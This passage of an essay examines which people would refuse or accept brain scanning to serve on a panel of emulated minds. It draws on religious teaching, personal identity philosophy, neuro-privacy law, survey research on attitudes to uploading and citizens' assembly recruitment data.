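For many Buddhists, the problem is how soon after death a scan must start. Some East Asian Buddhists leave a body untouched for eight hours or more while they chant, and Tibetan Buddhists believe that a subtle consciousness can stay in the body for days. Brain tissue decays too quickly for a scan to be delayed that long, so these Buddhists may have to refuse one even if they don't object to dissection itself.

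### Whether the emulation would be the person

Few Christian, Jewish or Muslim theologians think God needs an intact body to raise someone on the last day, though organisers might expect believers to refuse destructive scanning for that reason. People have always died in fires and at sea, and a God who can raise them can presumably raise someone whose brain has been divided into three million pieces. A more serious objection, which applies even to the harmless scan, is that software is the wrong kind of thing to continue a person's existence.

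The Catholic objection appears in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial intelligence from the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education. The note holds that a human being has a single nature, both material and spiritual, rather than being a soul housed in a body. If so, there is no separate core of the person for a scan to extract. The note adds that the human spirit can't know things in its normal way without a body, which would cast doubt on whether an emulation could think, as well as on whether the person would survive as one.

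The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) comes closer to discussing uploading. The commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, criticises the idea that self-awareness is a set of data that could be moved to something more durable than flesh. It compares this idea to Gnosticism, a family of ancient beliefs in which salvation meant escape from the body. The commission also fears a split between an enhanced, perhaps immortal humanity and everyone else, and points out that nobody knows who would have the power to decide. Even if the organisers scanned people gently, a small panel of very fast minds settling humanity's values would closely resemble what the commission fears.

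Protestants can make a similar case without Catholic philosophy. In *AI and the Afterlife*, written for the British Christian think tank Theos, Mladin (2024) argues that people who want to upload themselves are usually materialists, yet talk as if a person had an essence that could leave the body. Mladin thinks identity depends on the whole body and on relationships with other people, so a brain scan would miss much of it. Christians also hope for a resurrected body as a gift from God, whereas an upload would be a human project.

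People who aren't devout can be reluctant too. Mladin cites a 2023 Theos poll in which 67% of people in the UK rejected the idea of making a digital copy of themselves to outlive them. This is weak evidence about the panel, because the question concerned personal survival and didn't mention brain scans or any public purpose.

People who believe that a copy has no soul may still respond differently to an invitation to be scanned. One Catholic might happily accept a harmless scan because the result would only be a model, like a portrait. Another might refuse because they think letting a model speak for them on moral questions is a kind of lie. A survey that asked only about the soul would get the same answer from both.

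Many Hindus would expect the *atman*, the innermost self, to go on to its next birth whatever happened to the brain, so the emulation would not be that self. Buddhists can't object that a copy lacks a permanent soul, because they deny that anyone has one. The *Questions of King Milinda*, a classic Buddhist dialogue, compares rebirth to lighting one lamp from another, where the second flame is neither the same as the first nor wholly different. An emulation could fit that description rather well, though Buddhists attribute rebirth to karma rather than technology.

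Other objectors worry that the copy might be a person. Navon's *AI Personhood* draws on a principle in Jewish law that requires the stricter course whenever an act might break a biblical commandment. Navon concludes that people must treat an entity as a full person if there is reasonable doubt about whether it has human-level consciousness. Pausing an emulated deliberator, running it again from the start or deleting a spare copy would then be very hard to justify. Making the scan harmless doesn't address this worry, but good terms might, so some people who refuse for this reason are conditional refusers.

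### When a whole people refuses

In all these cases the invited person decides, however much their teachers influence them, but some communities hold that the decision doesn't belong to one person.

Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, traditionally regard the head as the most *tapu* part of the body, meaning sacred and set apart. They customarily keep food and other everyday things away from it. After a death, relatives stay with the body until burial, and the wider family has a say in what happens to it. In the nineteenth century, Europeans bought and collected preserved Māori heads, which New Zealand's national museum is still bringing back. A foreign team's proposal to take away a brain and slice it would conflict with these customs and recall that trade.

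This objection applies most obviously to the two destructive offers. A harmless scan would leave the head intact, but it might still mean treating something *tapu* as ordinary data. Not all Māori object to the same things. Melanie Cheung, a Māori neuroscientist, worked with colleagues on ways to study human brain tissue in keeping with custom, including prayer in the laboratory.

The best-documented case of communal refusal involves DNA collection. In 1991 the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza and several colleagues proposed what became the Human Genome Diversity Project, which would collect DNA from hundreds of populations, especially isolated ones, before they dispersed or died out. The scientists saw it as a way to include peoples whom geneticists had ignored. Campaigners called it the Vampire Project, and many of those peoples first heard about it from them.

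In 1993 Indigenous delegates meeting in Whakatāne, New Zealand, adopted the Mataatua Declaration, which called for a halt to the Human Genome Diversity Project until Indigenous peoples had discussed, understood and approved it. Some objectors believed that genes belonged to ancestors and descendants as well as to the person who carried them. Others feared that companies would profit, or resented scientists who seemed more interested in preserving Indigenous peoples' DNA than their land. In 1995 the United States government obtained a patent on a cell line from a man of the Hagahai people in Papua New Guinea. The cell line came from separate research, and the government later gave up the patent, but the episode confirmed the objectors' suspicions.

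The project never reached its planned size. In 2002, researchers did gain access to a collection of about a thousand samples from some fifty populations, assembled largely from material that laboratories already had. It includes no samples from Indigenous people from the United States or Canada, or from Aboriginal Australians. Scientists have used it ever since to study human diversity worldwide.

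The project is a useful comparison for the emulated panel. It usually asked only for some blood, yet whole peoples refused because of what the sample meant and who would control it. A brain scan is a much bigger request. It would also expose other people's private information, since the emulation would remember relatives, ceremonies and perhaps knowledge that a community doesn't share with outsiders. The main weakness of the comparison is that the project singled out Indigenous peoples, which a lottery wouldn't do.

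Communal refusal is also more likely than individual refusal to leave a group out of the sample entirely, even when the same number would accept on average. Suppose the organisers invite 1,000 members of a small community, and each independently has a 1% chance of accepting. On average ten will accept, and the chance that nobody does is roughly one in 23,000. Now suppose the members follow their leaders, who have a 10% chance of approving the project, and that a tenth of the members accept if the leaders approve and none do otherwise. The average is still ten, but there is a 90% chance that nobody accepts, however many members are invited.

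The same dependence makes communal refusal easier to reverse in one respect, because a single agreement with the leaders could let every member take part, while people who refuse individually have nobody to negotiate for them. In the 1990s, the Human Genome Diversity Project's North American committee tried seeking group agreement, with a model protocol that required researchers to get a group's consent as well as each donor's.

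The bioethicist Eric Juengst objected that this approach was confused. Groups overlap, many have no recognised leaders, and the boundaries that geneticists draw may not match the ones people live by. A member may also want to take part when the leaders have refused. The organisers must then either override the community or let other people decide for an adult. Scanning that person would also add a member of the community to the panel, but not one who shared its objection.

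### What the law does with such objections

Under several governments' laws, religious objections can prevent an autopsy even when officials want to know why someone died. In New York, a relative or friend can object that an autopsy would violate the dead person's religious beliefs. The authorities may then go ahead only for a compelling public reason, such as a homicide investigation or an immediate threat to public health, or with a court's permission. Californians can sign a certificate stating that an autopsy would be against their religion, and a coroner has to respect it unless there's reason to suspect a crime or a dangerous contagious disease. New Zealand's coroners must consider whether examining the body would offend people because of their customs or spiritual beliefs, and the immediate family can usually object.

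Abraham Isaac Kook, chief rabbi in Palestine before independence, had forbidden medical autopsies on Jewish bodies. In 1949 Hadassah Hospital and Chief Rabbi Isaac Herzog agreed on four exceptions, which became law in 1953: when civil law required an autopsy, when the cause of death was in doubt, when an autopsy could help save lives, and when the disease was hereditary and surviving relatives might benefit. Religious Israelis came to believe that doctors were using the exceptions far too freely, and after years of protest Israel's parliament gave families much more control around 1980.

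An essay in Jacob and Zemer's *Re-examining progressive halakhah* finds little or no opposition in American secular law to a coroner's power to order an autopsy, so these exemptions limit a power that most people accept. They show that a well-organised minority can win protection, but not how many people share its beliefs. Even so, if legislators let a family's faith obstruct an official inquiry into a death, they're unlikely to give it less weight against a voluntary project whose benefits are speculative. Families already have a strong position when no coroner is involved. *Autopsy Pathology*, an American manual, notes that hospitals in states such as California have to record any consent to an autopsy that a family gives by telephone. Relatives of someone who had signed up for a scan after death might well expect the same control, and could stop it.

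### Believers who welcome uploading

The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006 and independent of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, makes the most developed religious case for technologies of this kind. Its members start from two Latter-day Saint doctrines that most other Christians reject: that spirit is a refined form of matter and that humans can become like God. They conclude that God intends people to use science to bring about immortality and even resurrection. They argue that God could raise the dead through engineers, just as God heals the sick through doctors.

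However, the argument doesn't directly support emulation. Latter-day Saint scripture connects the fullness of joy with the union of spirit and physical matter, so a mind with no body would be at most a stage towards that joy. The association is tiny compared with the church, which has about 17 million members, but if the organisers reserved seats for Latter-day Saints, the association's members could easily fill most of them.

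Nikolai Fedorov, a devout Russian Orthodox librarian who died in 1903, taught that humanity had a duty to resurrect all its ancestors by scientific means. Terasem, a movement co-founded by the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, encourages its followers to store detailed records of their minds so that future software can revive them. These followers would probably be among the first to accept an invitation to be scanned.

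John Polkinghorne, a Cambridge physicist and Anglican priest, described the soul as an "information-bearing pattern" that organises the body's matter at any given time, which is close to the idea behind brain emulation. Mladin quotes this description and considers it consistent with ordinary Christian teaching. Polkinghorne expected God to restore the pattern in a new body, and wasn't arguing for uploading. But a Christian who accepts his account can't object that a pattern is the wrong kind of thing to preserve a person. They would have to argue that no scan could capture enough of the pattern, or that only God may restore it. Mladin makes roughly the first argument, and suggests that only God could upload a whole person because people are bound up with everything around them.

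The Dalai Lama has been more open than most Christian leaders to the idea of a conscious computer. In conversations with scientists published in 1992 as *Gentle Bridges*, he said that he couldn't rule out a stream of consciousness entering a computer if the physical conditions and the karma were right. This view would only partly help the organisers, because the computer would acquire its consciousness through something like rebirth, and nothing guarantees that it would be the consciousness of the person whose brain they had scanned.

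## Bodily integrity and the fear that scanning is death

People can also refuse a brain scan for reasons that aren't religious. Some don't want anyone to cut into them or strangers to search their memories, and many suspect that the scan would kill them and leave a copy in their place. These refusals make the panel less representative only if the people who refuse also differ in their other views from those who accept, and there's some evidence that they do.

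### Rights over the body and the mind

Bodily integrity is a person's right to decide what others may do to their body. Courts protect it even when somebody else's life depends on a fairly small sacrifice. In 1978 Robert McFall, an American with a deadly bone marrow disease, sued his cousin David Shimp for refusing to give him marrow. The judge called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible but wouldn't order him to donate, and McFall died soon afterwards. The organisers of a panel of emulated people could hardly claim that anyone is obliged to have their brain scanned, however much good they expected the deliberation to do.

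Mental privacy is a person's right to keep their thoughts, feelings and memories to themselves. It used to need little legal protection because nobody could access thoughts that a person didn't share. Brain-recording devices are starting to change that. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and information from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells brain-recording headsets, to delete the data it held on a former senator. Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024.

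The broadest agreement so far is the non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's member states adopted on 12 November 2025. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* reports that it covers a technology's whole life, from design to disposal. Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech 'wild west'* (2025) reports that it defines neural data as a new category in need of protection. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) adds that the protection extends to information that could reveal mental states, and lists surveillance and coercion among the risks.

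The Recommendation also warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity, according to ITEdgeNews' *Ethics of neurotechnology*. An emulated deliberator could be monitored in this way, because all of its thoughts would pass through its employer's computers.

### Why a complete copy is worse than a tissue sample

A researcher with a piece of someone's brain might discover that they had Alzheimer's disease or carried a particular gene, but couldn't learn from it how they voted. Someone who held an emulation could ask it a thousand times, trying different approaches and restoring the file after each attempt, until it answered. A thief who copied the file would have the whole person, and the organisers might never notice. Whoever controlled the hardware could also threaten the emulation, hurt it or delete it.

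Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, found that people worry about these things. Their 128 participants spent about 70 minutes on a website that told the stories of two uploaded characters, then ranked their three biggest worries from a list of 13. Mental abuse or torture ranked first, followed by the fear that life would lose its meaning. Hacking and loss of privacy tied for third with being just a copy. Ownership of one's own mind and religious or spiritual objections tied close behind. One of the two stories came from a horror game, which may explain some of the concern about torture.

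The worry about ownership has some basis in law. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California ruled that John Moore, a leukaemia patient, didn't own the cells that his doctors had taken from his spleen and turned into a patented cell line, although he could sue them for hiding their plans. If courts reasoned the same way about brain scans, an emulation might be somebody else's property.

Privacy law would probably not help much, because legislators wrote it for information about people, and an emulation might also be a person. Many privacy laws let people demand that a company delete their data. After a harmless scan, a volunteer could change their mind and make that demand while the emulation pleaded to keep running. After a fatal scan, there might be nobody with rights over the file. The European Union's data protection regulation doesn't apply to the dead, though member countries can make their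 own rules for them. No legal system yet treats software as a person.

In principle, people who refuse for these reasons are conditional refusers, since the organisers could promise strict security, a ban on unauthorised copies and a right to quit. But those promises would have to hold for as long as the file existed, under governments and owners that nobody can foresee. People who distrust powerful institutions have good reason to doubt these promises, so they would probably be underrepresented on the panel. This would be a serious gap, since the panel would itself be a powerful institution.

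### Consent to a fatal scan

Under today's law, a healthy volunteer almost certainly could not validly consent to a scan that ends their biological life. In most countries, a victim's consent is no defence to homicide. Germany treats killing on request as a separate offence with a lighter sentence than murder. Surgeons can't take the heart of a living parent who wants to give it to a dying child.

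Research ethics leads to the same answer, with one possible exception. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, rules out experiments when there is reason to expect that someone will die, "except, perhaps" those in which the doctors also serve as subjects. That exception might cover a neuroscientist who wanted to be scanned, but not someone invited by lottery.

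Assisted dying laws are the closest thing to a legal route. In 2018 Nectome, an American start-up, announced plans to preserve the brains of terminally ill people by pumping in embalming chemicals while the patients were alive and under anaesthetic. Its founders, who described the procedure as 100 percent fatal, believed California's assisted dying law would allow it. Twenty-five people paid a refundable deposit of $10,000 to join a waiting list. After neuroscientists objected, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its research contract with the company. Those 25 people have probably come closer than anyone else to accepting a living scan, but they sought out the company themselves, so we can learn almost nothing from them about how many people would accept an unexpected invitation.

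Relying on assisted dying laws would also distort the sample, because the organisers could recruit only seriously ill people in the minority of countries that have such laws. Most of those countries are in Europe, the Americas and Australasia, so nearly everyone in Africa and Asia would be excluded without being asked.

A legal ban doesn't settle whether consent could be morally valid. The usual test is whether a person is competent, free from pressure and informed. Organisers can check competence and, with more difficulty, pressure. Informing the volunteer is harder, because nobody can tell them whether they would survive as the emulation. Asking the first emulation wouldn't help, because it would remember signing the consent form and feel sure it had survived, whether or not it had.

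This uncertainty doesn't necessarily invalidate consent. A volunteer can understand that their body will die and that nobody knows whether they will die with it, and still think the project is worth it. The strongest consent might come from someone who believes the scan will kill them and agrees anyway, as people sometimes do when they give their lives for others. Consent is weaker when a volunteer agrees only because they feel certain of waking up. But people who feel certain are probably the most likely to accept.

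Even a volunteer's perfect consent might not cover the emulation. The organisers would need to let the emulation quit whether it is the same person, who should keep every research subject's right to withdraw at any time, or a new person, who never agreed to anything. John Stuart Mill held that people can't validly sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up for good. A contract that bound an emulation to deliberate for a thousand years of its own time would have much the same fault.

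### Whether the scanned person survives

Philosophers distinguish being exactly alike (qualitative identity) from being one and the same thing (numerical identity). Two new copies of a book are exactly alike but are two books. A perfect emulation would have a mind exactly like the volunteer's at the moment of the scan, but people disagree about whether it would be the volunteer.

On the psychological account, a person survives as long as their memories, intentions and character continue in the right way. Someone of 60 may have forgotten being six and still be the same person, because overlapping chains of memory connect the two ages. A good emulation would continue these chains, so the volunteer would survive the scan.

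Copies are a problem for this account. If the organisers ran two emulations, they would have equal claims to be the volunteer, but one person can't be two people. In a blog post, the Oxford Uehiro Centre compares uploading to an early embryo that splits into identical twins. The twins are two separate individuals, so they can't both be the original embryo.

One reply is the closest continuer theory, on which a person continues as whatever is most like them, provided that nothing else is equally close. This has the strange consequence that a volunteer could become the emulation only if the scan destroyed the original and produced a single emulation. After a harmless scan, the living volunteer would still be the closest continuer, so the emulation would be somebody else. Other philosophers accept that one person can branch into several, each of whom starts out as the original and then develops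 separately. Thornton and colleagues thought this branching view best fitted most of their participants' answers.

On the biological account, a person is a living organism, or depends on one particular living brain. One argument for this account is that a newborn has hardly any memories, and a patient in a permanent coma may have lost them all, yet each seems to be the same individual as the adult who lived in between. Slicing the brain kills the organism, so on this view the volunteer would die, and the emulation would be someone new who believed they had lived the volunteer's life.

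Defenders of uploading often respond with a thought experiment in which tiny machines replace the neurons one at a time, each copying its neuron's behaviour exactly, until no living neurons are left. Nobody dies from losing one neuron, so it's hard to say when the person would have died. A believer in the biological account can reply that harmless steps may add up to a fatal change, just as a man who loses one hair at a time eventually goes bald. The thought experiment also wouldn't help the organisers much, because destructive scanning isn't gradual.

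The third account makes survival depend on a soul, or some further fact about who someone is that no description of their body and psychology would capture. On this account, the emulation is the volunteer only if it has the volunteer's soul, or if the further fact holds, and nobody could check either.

| Account | Living scan | Scan after natural death | Harmless scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | volunteer survives as the emulation | volunteer resumes life as the emulation | both have a claim to be the volunteer |
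| Closest continuer | survives, if there is only one emulation | resumes, if there is only one emulation | volunteer stays in the body |
| Biological | volunteer dies | volunteer had already died | volunteer stays in the body |
| Soul-based | depends on where the soul goes | depends on where the soul goes | volunteer probably stays in the body |

The fear that scanning is death is a reason to refuse a scan while alive, but not after death. Someone who holds the biological account could agree to be scanned after a natural death, much as they might write a memoir, since they would lose nothing by it. Many of these refusers are therefore probably conditional, and would accept a scan after death.

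People close to death may also find the living scan more attractive. *From Carbon to Silicon* (Taveira, 2025), a student thesis arguing that a person can survive uploading, begins with a car crash victim who has hours to live and can choose either an upload or a dangerous brain transplant. Someone in that position has far less to lose than a healthy 30-year-old if the upload turns out not to be the same person.

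Most people invited will never have chosen between these accounts, and their reactions may depend on the wording. In 1970 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a machine that swaps two people's memories and characters. When people hear it described as a swap, they tend to think that each person has moved to the other's body. But if they were told that they would be tortured tomorrow, after having their memories replaced with another person's, most would still be afraid, even though the same thing is happening to them. According to *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, such apparent inconsistencies have led many philosophers to doubt that these cases are useful for building theories. The organisers could describe the same procedure as "we will move your mind to a computer" or "we will copy your brain and destroy it", and the first description would probably bring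 in more volunteers.

### What philosophers expect

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked academic philosophers what would happen to a person if a digital emulation replaced their brain. Of the roughly 1,000 who answered, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would die, 27.5% accepted or leaned towards survival, and 18.4% gave some other answer.

Philosophers were more divided about a teletransporter than about uploading. A teletransporter destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter; 40.1% considered this death and 35.2% survival. The duplicate would be flesh and blood, so the lower survival figure for uploading suggests that some philosophers would accept being copied but not becoming software.

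Answers to the survey's question about personal identity suggest the same. The psychological account was the most popular at 43.7%, compared with 19.1% for the biological account and 14.9% for a further fact. Even if everyone who expected to survive uploading favoured the psychological account, more than a third of its supporters must have given another answer about uploading. Many of them may doubt that software could be conscious, as only 39.2% of philosophers thought that any future AI systems would be.

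Religion does not explain most of these answers. About 19% of the philosophers in the survey believed in God, so even if all of them had answered "death", they would make up only about a third of the people who did.

The survey also has a response problem, because only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed it and most of them could skip the uploading question. But the organisers required a random sixth of participants to consider that question, and the results for this group were very similar, with about twice as many choosing death as survival. Philosophers are mostly male and mostly from English-speaking countries, so their percentages are not a reliable estimate for humanity. The results do show that people who know the arguments well, and who mostly have no religious reason to object, often expect a scan to kill them.

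If people who expect to survive a living scan are much more likely to accept one, the panel will lean heavily towards the psychological account of personal identity. It would then be a poor judge of whether emulations are people, or whether humanity should upload itself, because its members would have staked their lives on one answer.

### Who disapproves of uploading

Most of what psychologists know about public attitudes to mind uploading comes from Michael Laakasuo's group in Helsinki, who have used versions of the same short story since 2018. In the story, a scientist injects himself with tiny robots, which replace his neurons one by one and copy their functions to a computer. When they finish, his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rate statements such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct way", and the researchers average the ratings into a score.

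Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, gave the story to 952 people in four studies, one with Americans online and the others with Finnish students and visitors to a Finnish library. People who liked science fiction approved more. People who put great moral weight on purity and decency approved less, as did those more easily disgusted by sexual matters. Older people tended to disapprove. Religious Americans were more likely to condemn the scientist even after the researchers controlled for their views on purity, but in Finland religion made no difference after they controlled for people's other moral values.

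The researchers also varied whether the scientist moved to a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, and whether his heart stopped along with his brain. Neither change made a detectable difference. The researchers concluded that people object to the transfer of the mind itself. That may be right, but the scientist's original brain stops working in every version, so the studies can't show how many objectors would accept a harmless scan.

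A result about suicide is hard to interpret. The paper reports that people who condemned suicide approved of uploading more, and takes this as a sign that they didn't see uploading as suicide. But it also says that high scores on the suicide scale mean approval, which would reverse the finding. The link faded once the researchers included moral values, so it is weak evidence either way.

The group next studied personality. Some AI safety researchers had worried that the first people to upload themselves would be callous people who wanted power. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) expected psychopathic people to approve more of uploading, but instead found a link with Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others for personal gain. People who would harm one person to save several also approved more. If these people were also more willing to accept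 a scan, the panel would have too many manipulators and too many members who had already taken one side in a central dispute about ethics.

Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, used the same survey of 1,007 people to study belief in an afterlife. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval of the scientist was 4.58 among people who believed nothing of a person outlives the body, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among believers in some form of afterlife. People who felt their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less, whatever they believed about death.

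The gap between believers and non-believers is too large to attribute to chance, but modest. The middle of the scale is 4, so the average believer was almost neutral. Judging from the published margins of error, scores within each group typically differed from the group's average by about 1.5 points, more than twice the 0.67-point gap between the groups. If you picked one believer and one non-believer at random, the believer would be more approving about 37% of the time.

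A modest gap in average attitudes could still produce a large gap in acceptance if very few people accept. Suppose that approval scores follow a bell curve, and that people accept only if their score is above a threshold that 1% of non-believers reach. About 0.27% of believers would reach it, so non-believers would be nearly four times as likely to accept. If the threshold were low enough for half of non-believers to reach it, about 32% of believers would too, and non-believers would be only about one and a half times as likely to accept.

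The sample does not represent the world's population. Participants were native English speakers who took surveys for money on a website, and about 60% had a degree. About 65% of those recruited were atheists or agnostics, whereas most people in the world have a religion. The researchers also grouped together everyone who expected some kind of life after death, whether rebirth or resurrection. Hindus, Buddhists and Catholics have quite different reasons to accept or refuse a scan, so the average for believers could hide large differences between them.

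### From approval to acceptance

People can approve of somebody else's decision without agreeing to do the same themselves. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues make a similar point about glasses, which most people don't need but hardly anyone condemns others for wearing. Someone might defend the scientist's right to upload himself and still ignore the organisers' letter.

The story also leaves out some of the strongest reasons to refuse. It describes the scientist waking up inside the computer, which gives readers a reason to assume he survived. His robots replace his neurons gradually, so nobody preserves or slices his brain. He volunteers for his own experiment, and no organisation keeps the file or sets him to work. Approval of the scientist therefore probably overstates how many people would accept the organisers' invitation.

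Thornton and colleagues found that 38% of their participants would upload if their bodies were dying. With only 128 people, chance could easily shift that figure by eight points in either direction. In the group's 2020 survey of 82 people, just over a quarter were willing. The samples are too small to establish a trend, and an hour of stories about uploaded characters may have changed people's minds. Willingness was lower in the British poll that Mladin cites, but that poll didn't ask people to imagine they were dying. Only 28% of Thornton's participants would accept surviving as a copy.

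Their other answers suggest which terms would matter. The thought of no longer being strictly human troubled most of them. Just over half wanted a physical body, and life as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular option. A fixed extra span of life of their own choosing appealed to more people than living forever, partly because some feared being unable to die. The organisers could address that fear by letting emulations quit.

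Offering people what they most wanted would be harder. When participants ranked the attractions of uploading, being there for loved ones after death came far ahead of everything else, while helping humanity to survive came eighth out of 13. An emulated deliberator would spend centuries of its own time debating with strangers on humanity's behalf, and if it ran a thousand times faster than its family, it could hardly hold a conversation with them.

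## Who declines a citizens' assembly lottery

Citizens' assemblies show how people respond to a real invitation, rather than to the imagined choice in surveys about uploading. But an assembly takes only a few days, so we can't use acceptance rates to predict how many people would agree to a scan. Assemblies are a better guide to whether a lottery with quotas produces a panel with the same range of opinion as the public.

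### How many people accept

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a database of assemblies and similar events. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, found 343 entries with a usable acceptance rate. The median rate was 4%, nine in ten were below 11%, and only four were above 40%. These figures are rough because about half the entries give no rate, and Spada and Peixoto discarded 26 that gave it as 0% and one that gave it as 367%.

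Organisers also disagree about what counts as accepting. Recruiters for the 2017 Citizens' Assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 said they were interested in principle and 1,155 agreed to enter the pool. The acceptance rate was therefore 55% or 23%, depending on which group is counted. Recruiting people for a brain scan would involve more stages at which they could drop out.

Jacquet (2017), in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, lists acceptance rates from 1% for some American events to 30% for the Australian Citizens' Parliament, and warns that organisers calculated them in very different ways. A country's experience with assemblies doesn't seem to guarantee a high rate. Spada and Peixoto report 10% and 7.5% for two assemblies in Ireland, which has held many, but 44% for one in Georgia, which had held almost none.

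When very few people accept, organisers may be tempted to recruit participants in other ways. In 2014, volunteers in the Belgian municipality of Grez-Doiceau phoned 115 randomly selected numbers to recruit for a local assembly called the G100. Only three of the 47 participants came through the lottery, and the rest came through friends, family and advertising. The organisers of an emulated panel could easily find volunteers this way too, but they would mostly get people who already wanted to be uploaded.

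### Why people decline

Jacquet interviewed people who had turned down the G100 or one of two other Belgian assemblies, all of which had acceptance rates of about 3%. Equality by Lot's *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (2017), a blog post about the study, puts the number of interviews at 34. Jacquet identified six reasons for declining:

- They concentrate on their private lives and leave public affairs to others.
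- They don't feel competent to discuss politics.
- They avoid public meetings.
- They have something else on that day.
- They feel alienated from politics.
- They doubt that the assembly will have any effect.

Some of these reasons would matter less for an emulated panel. Being scanned after death wouldn't require giving up a weekend, so shift workers and parents of small children could sign up as easily as anyone else. But people who feel unqualified to discuss local climate policy are unlikely to feel qualified to settle humanity's values, and those who distrust politicians may well distrust whoever runs the computers.

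In Germany, the consultancy ifok and the initiative Es geht LOS, which both organise public participation, sent staff to the homes of people who hadn't answered an invitation or a reminder. They collected more than 800 refusals, including some by phone and email, from a conference on energy policy and a series of meetings between voters and members of parliament. By ifok's estimate, organisers could have avoided only 3 to 7% of the refusals outright, by helping people who spoke little German, for example, or who worried about feeling out of place. About 70% had causes that organisers could partly address, such as lack of time, lack of interest or poor health. About 30% had causes they could do nothing about, such as work or a wedding. (The shares are approximate and add up to slightly more than 100%.)

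None of the main reasons ifok lists for declining is a moral objection to taking part. However, people may give a stranger on the doorstep a polite excuse instead of their real reason, and ifok sells this kind of outreach, so it has an interest in finding that refusals can be overcome. Still, most people who decline an assembly seem to be conditional refusers, or at least to have no strong feelings about the invitation. Asking for a brain scan would add firm refusers, and we can learn very little about them from these interviews.

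### Climate Assembly UK

Opinions can affect who accepts even when the invitation is only to a discussion. In November 2019, the organisers of Climate Assembly UK sent letters to 30,000 households, inviting people to help work out how the country should deal with climate change. They sent a fifth of the letters to the most deprived areas, where they expected fewer replies. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the letters reached about 60,000 eligible people, of whom 1,715 (2.9%) volunteered.

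Only four of the volunteers said they were "not at all concerned" about climate change. People with this view would have had 6.5 of the 110 seats if seats had matched their share of the population. At that share of the population, the letters would have reached about 3,500 of them, so roughly one in 900 accepted, compared with one in 33 of everyone else. This is close to the acceptance rate of one in 1,000 for worldview C in the invented population, which makes that rate more plausible than it may have seemed.

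With only four people, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 350 to one in 3,300. The population share is also uncertain, because Flanigan and colleagues took it from a 2016 survey and the assembly's organisers used a slightly lower figure. But on any of these numbers, people who weren't worried about the climate were far less likely to volunteer, since they had little reason to give up several weekends to discuss it.

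Unusually, the organisers had set a quota for concern about climate change, as well as for age, gender, education, ethnicity, region and whether people lived in a town or the country. The table compares the number of seats each group got with its proportional share, based on the organisers' population figures.

| Concern about climate change | Share of UK population | Proportional seats | Actual seats |
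|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 51.8% | 57 | 54 |
| Fairly concerned | 33.2% | 36.5 | 36 |
| Not very concerned | 9.3% | 10 | 16 |
| Not at all concerned | 5.1% | 5.6 | 3 |

The quota worked well for most of the scale. Involve, a charity that helped run the assembly, reports that 46% of members were very concerned at the start, compared with about 52% of the public, so environmentalists weren't over-represented.

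The organisers combined the two most sceptical groups and correctly described them as slightly over-represented, with 19 seats instead of about 16. But the extra seats went to people with mild doubts, while people with the strongest doubts had about half their share. The organisers of an emulated panel could easily do the same by replacing people who think a scan destroys the soul with people who are merely unsure.

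### Giving reluctant groups a better chance

Flanigan and colleagues used data from this assembly to test a way of undoing unequal acceptance. If one person has a 4% chance of accepting an invitation and another has a 1% chance, the second should be four times as likely to get a seat once both are in the pool. The two differences cancel out, so before the invitations go out, everyone has the same chance of ending up on the panel. For each person in the pool,

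chance of a seat = k × (1/q) ÷ (sum of 1/q for everyone in the pool)

where k is the number of seats and q is the person's acceptance probability.

In the invented population, people who hold A, B or C accept at rates of 4%, 1% and 0.1% respectively, so 1/q is 25, 100 and 1,000. The pool contains 2,000 volunteers who hold A, 300 who hold B and 20 who hold C, and the sum of 1/q over the pool is 100,000. With 100 seats to fill, each A volunteer has a 2.5% chance of a seat, each B volunteer has a 10% chance, and each C volunteer is certain of one. On average the panel has 50 members who hold A, 30 who hold B and 20 who hold C, the same proportions as in the population.

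In practice nobody knows q, and organisers can't work it out from the pool alone. Flanigan and colleagues therefore compared the pool with 1,915 people from the European Social Survey, which samples the general population. Statisticians call such a group "contaminated controls", because it includes some people who would have volunteered if invited.

Flanigan and colleagues then assumed that q, a person's chance of volunteering, is the product of several independent chances. One reflects reasons that could stop anybody, and each of the others reflects a characteristic, such as the person's age group or region. They chose the values that best explained the difference between the pool and the survey. They estimated the chance that applies to everybody at 8.8%. Highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to volunteer, and the least likely person in the pool had an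 estimated 0.78% chance of accepting.

With these estimates, the method gave every group analysed an expected number of seats within one of its proportional share. In a simulated population of 60 million, the assembly recruiters' usual procedure gave some people less than half the chance of being selected that they would have had in an equal lottery.

Flanigan and colleagues left concern about climate change out of their main analysis. People who weren't at all concerned were due 6.5 seats, but only four of them volunteered, so each would have needed 1.6 seats. The researchers propose sending many more letters. At the same acceptance rate, organisers would have had to reach about 100,000 people to find six or seven such volunteers on average.

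Like ordinary weighting, the method assumes that nobody's probability of accepting, q, is zero, because 1/q would then be undefined. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that a person who is certain to refuse can't be guaranteed representation.

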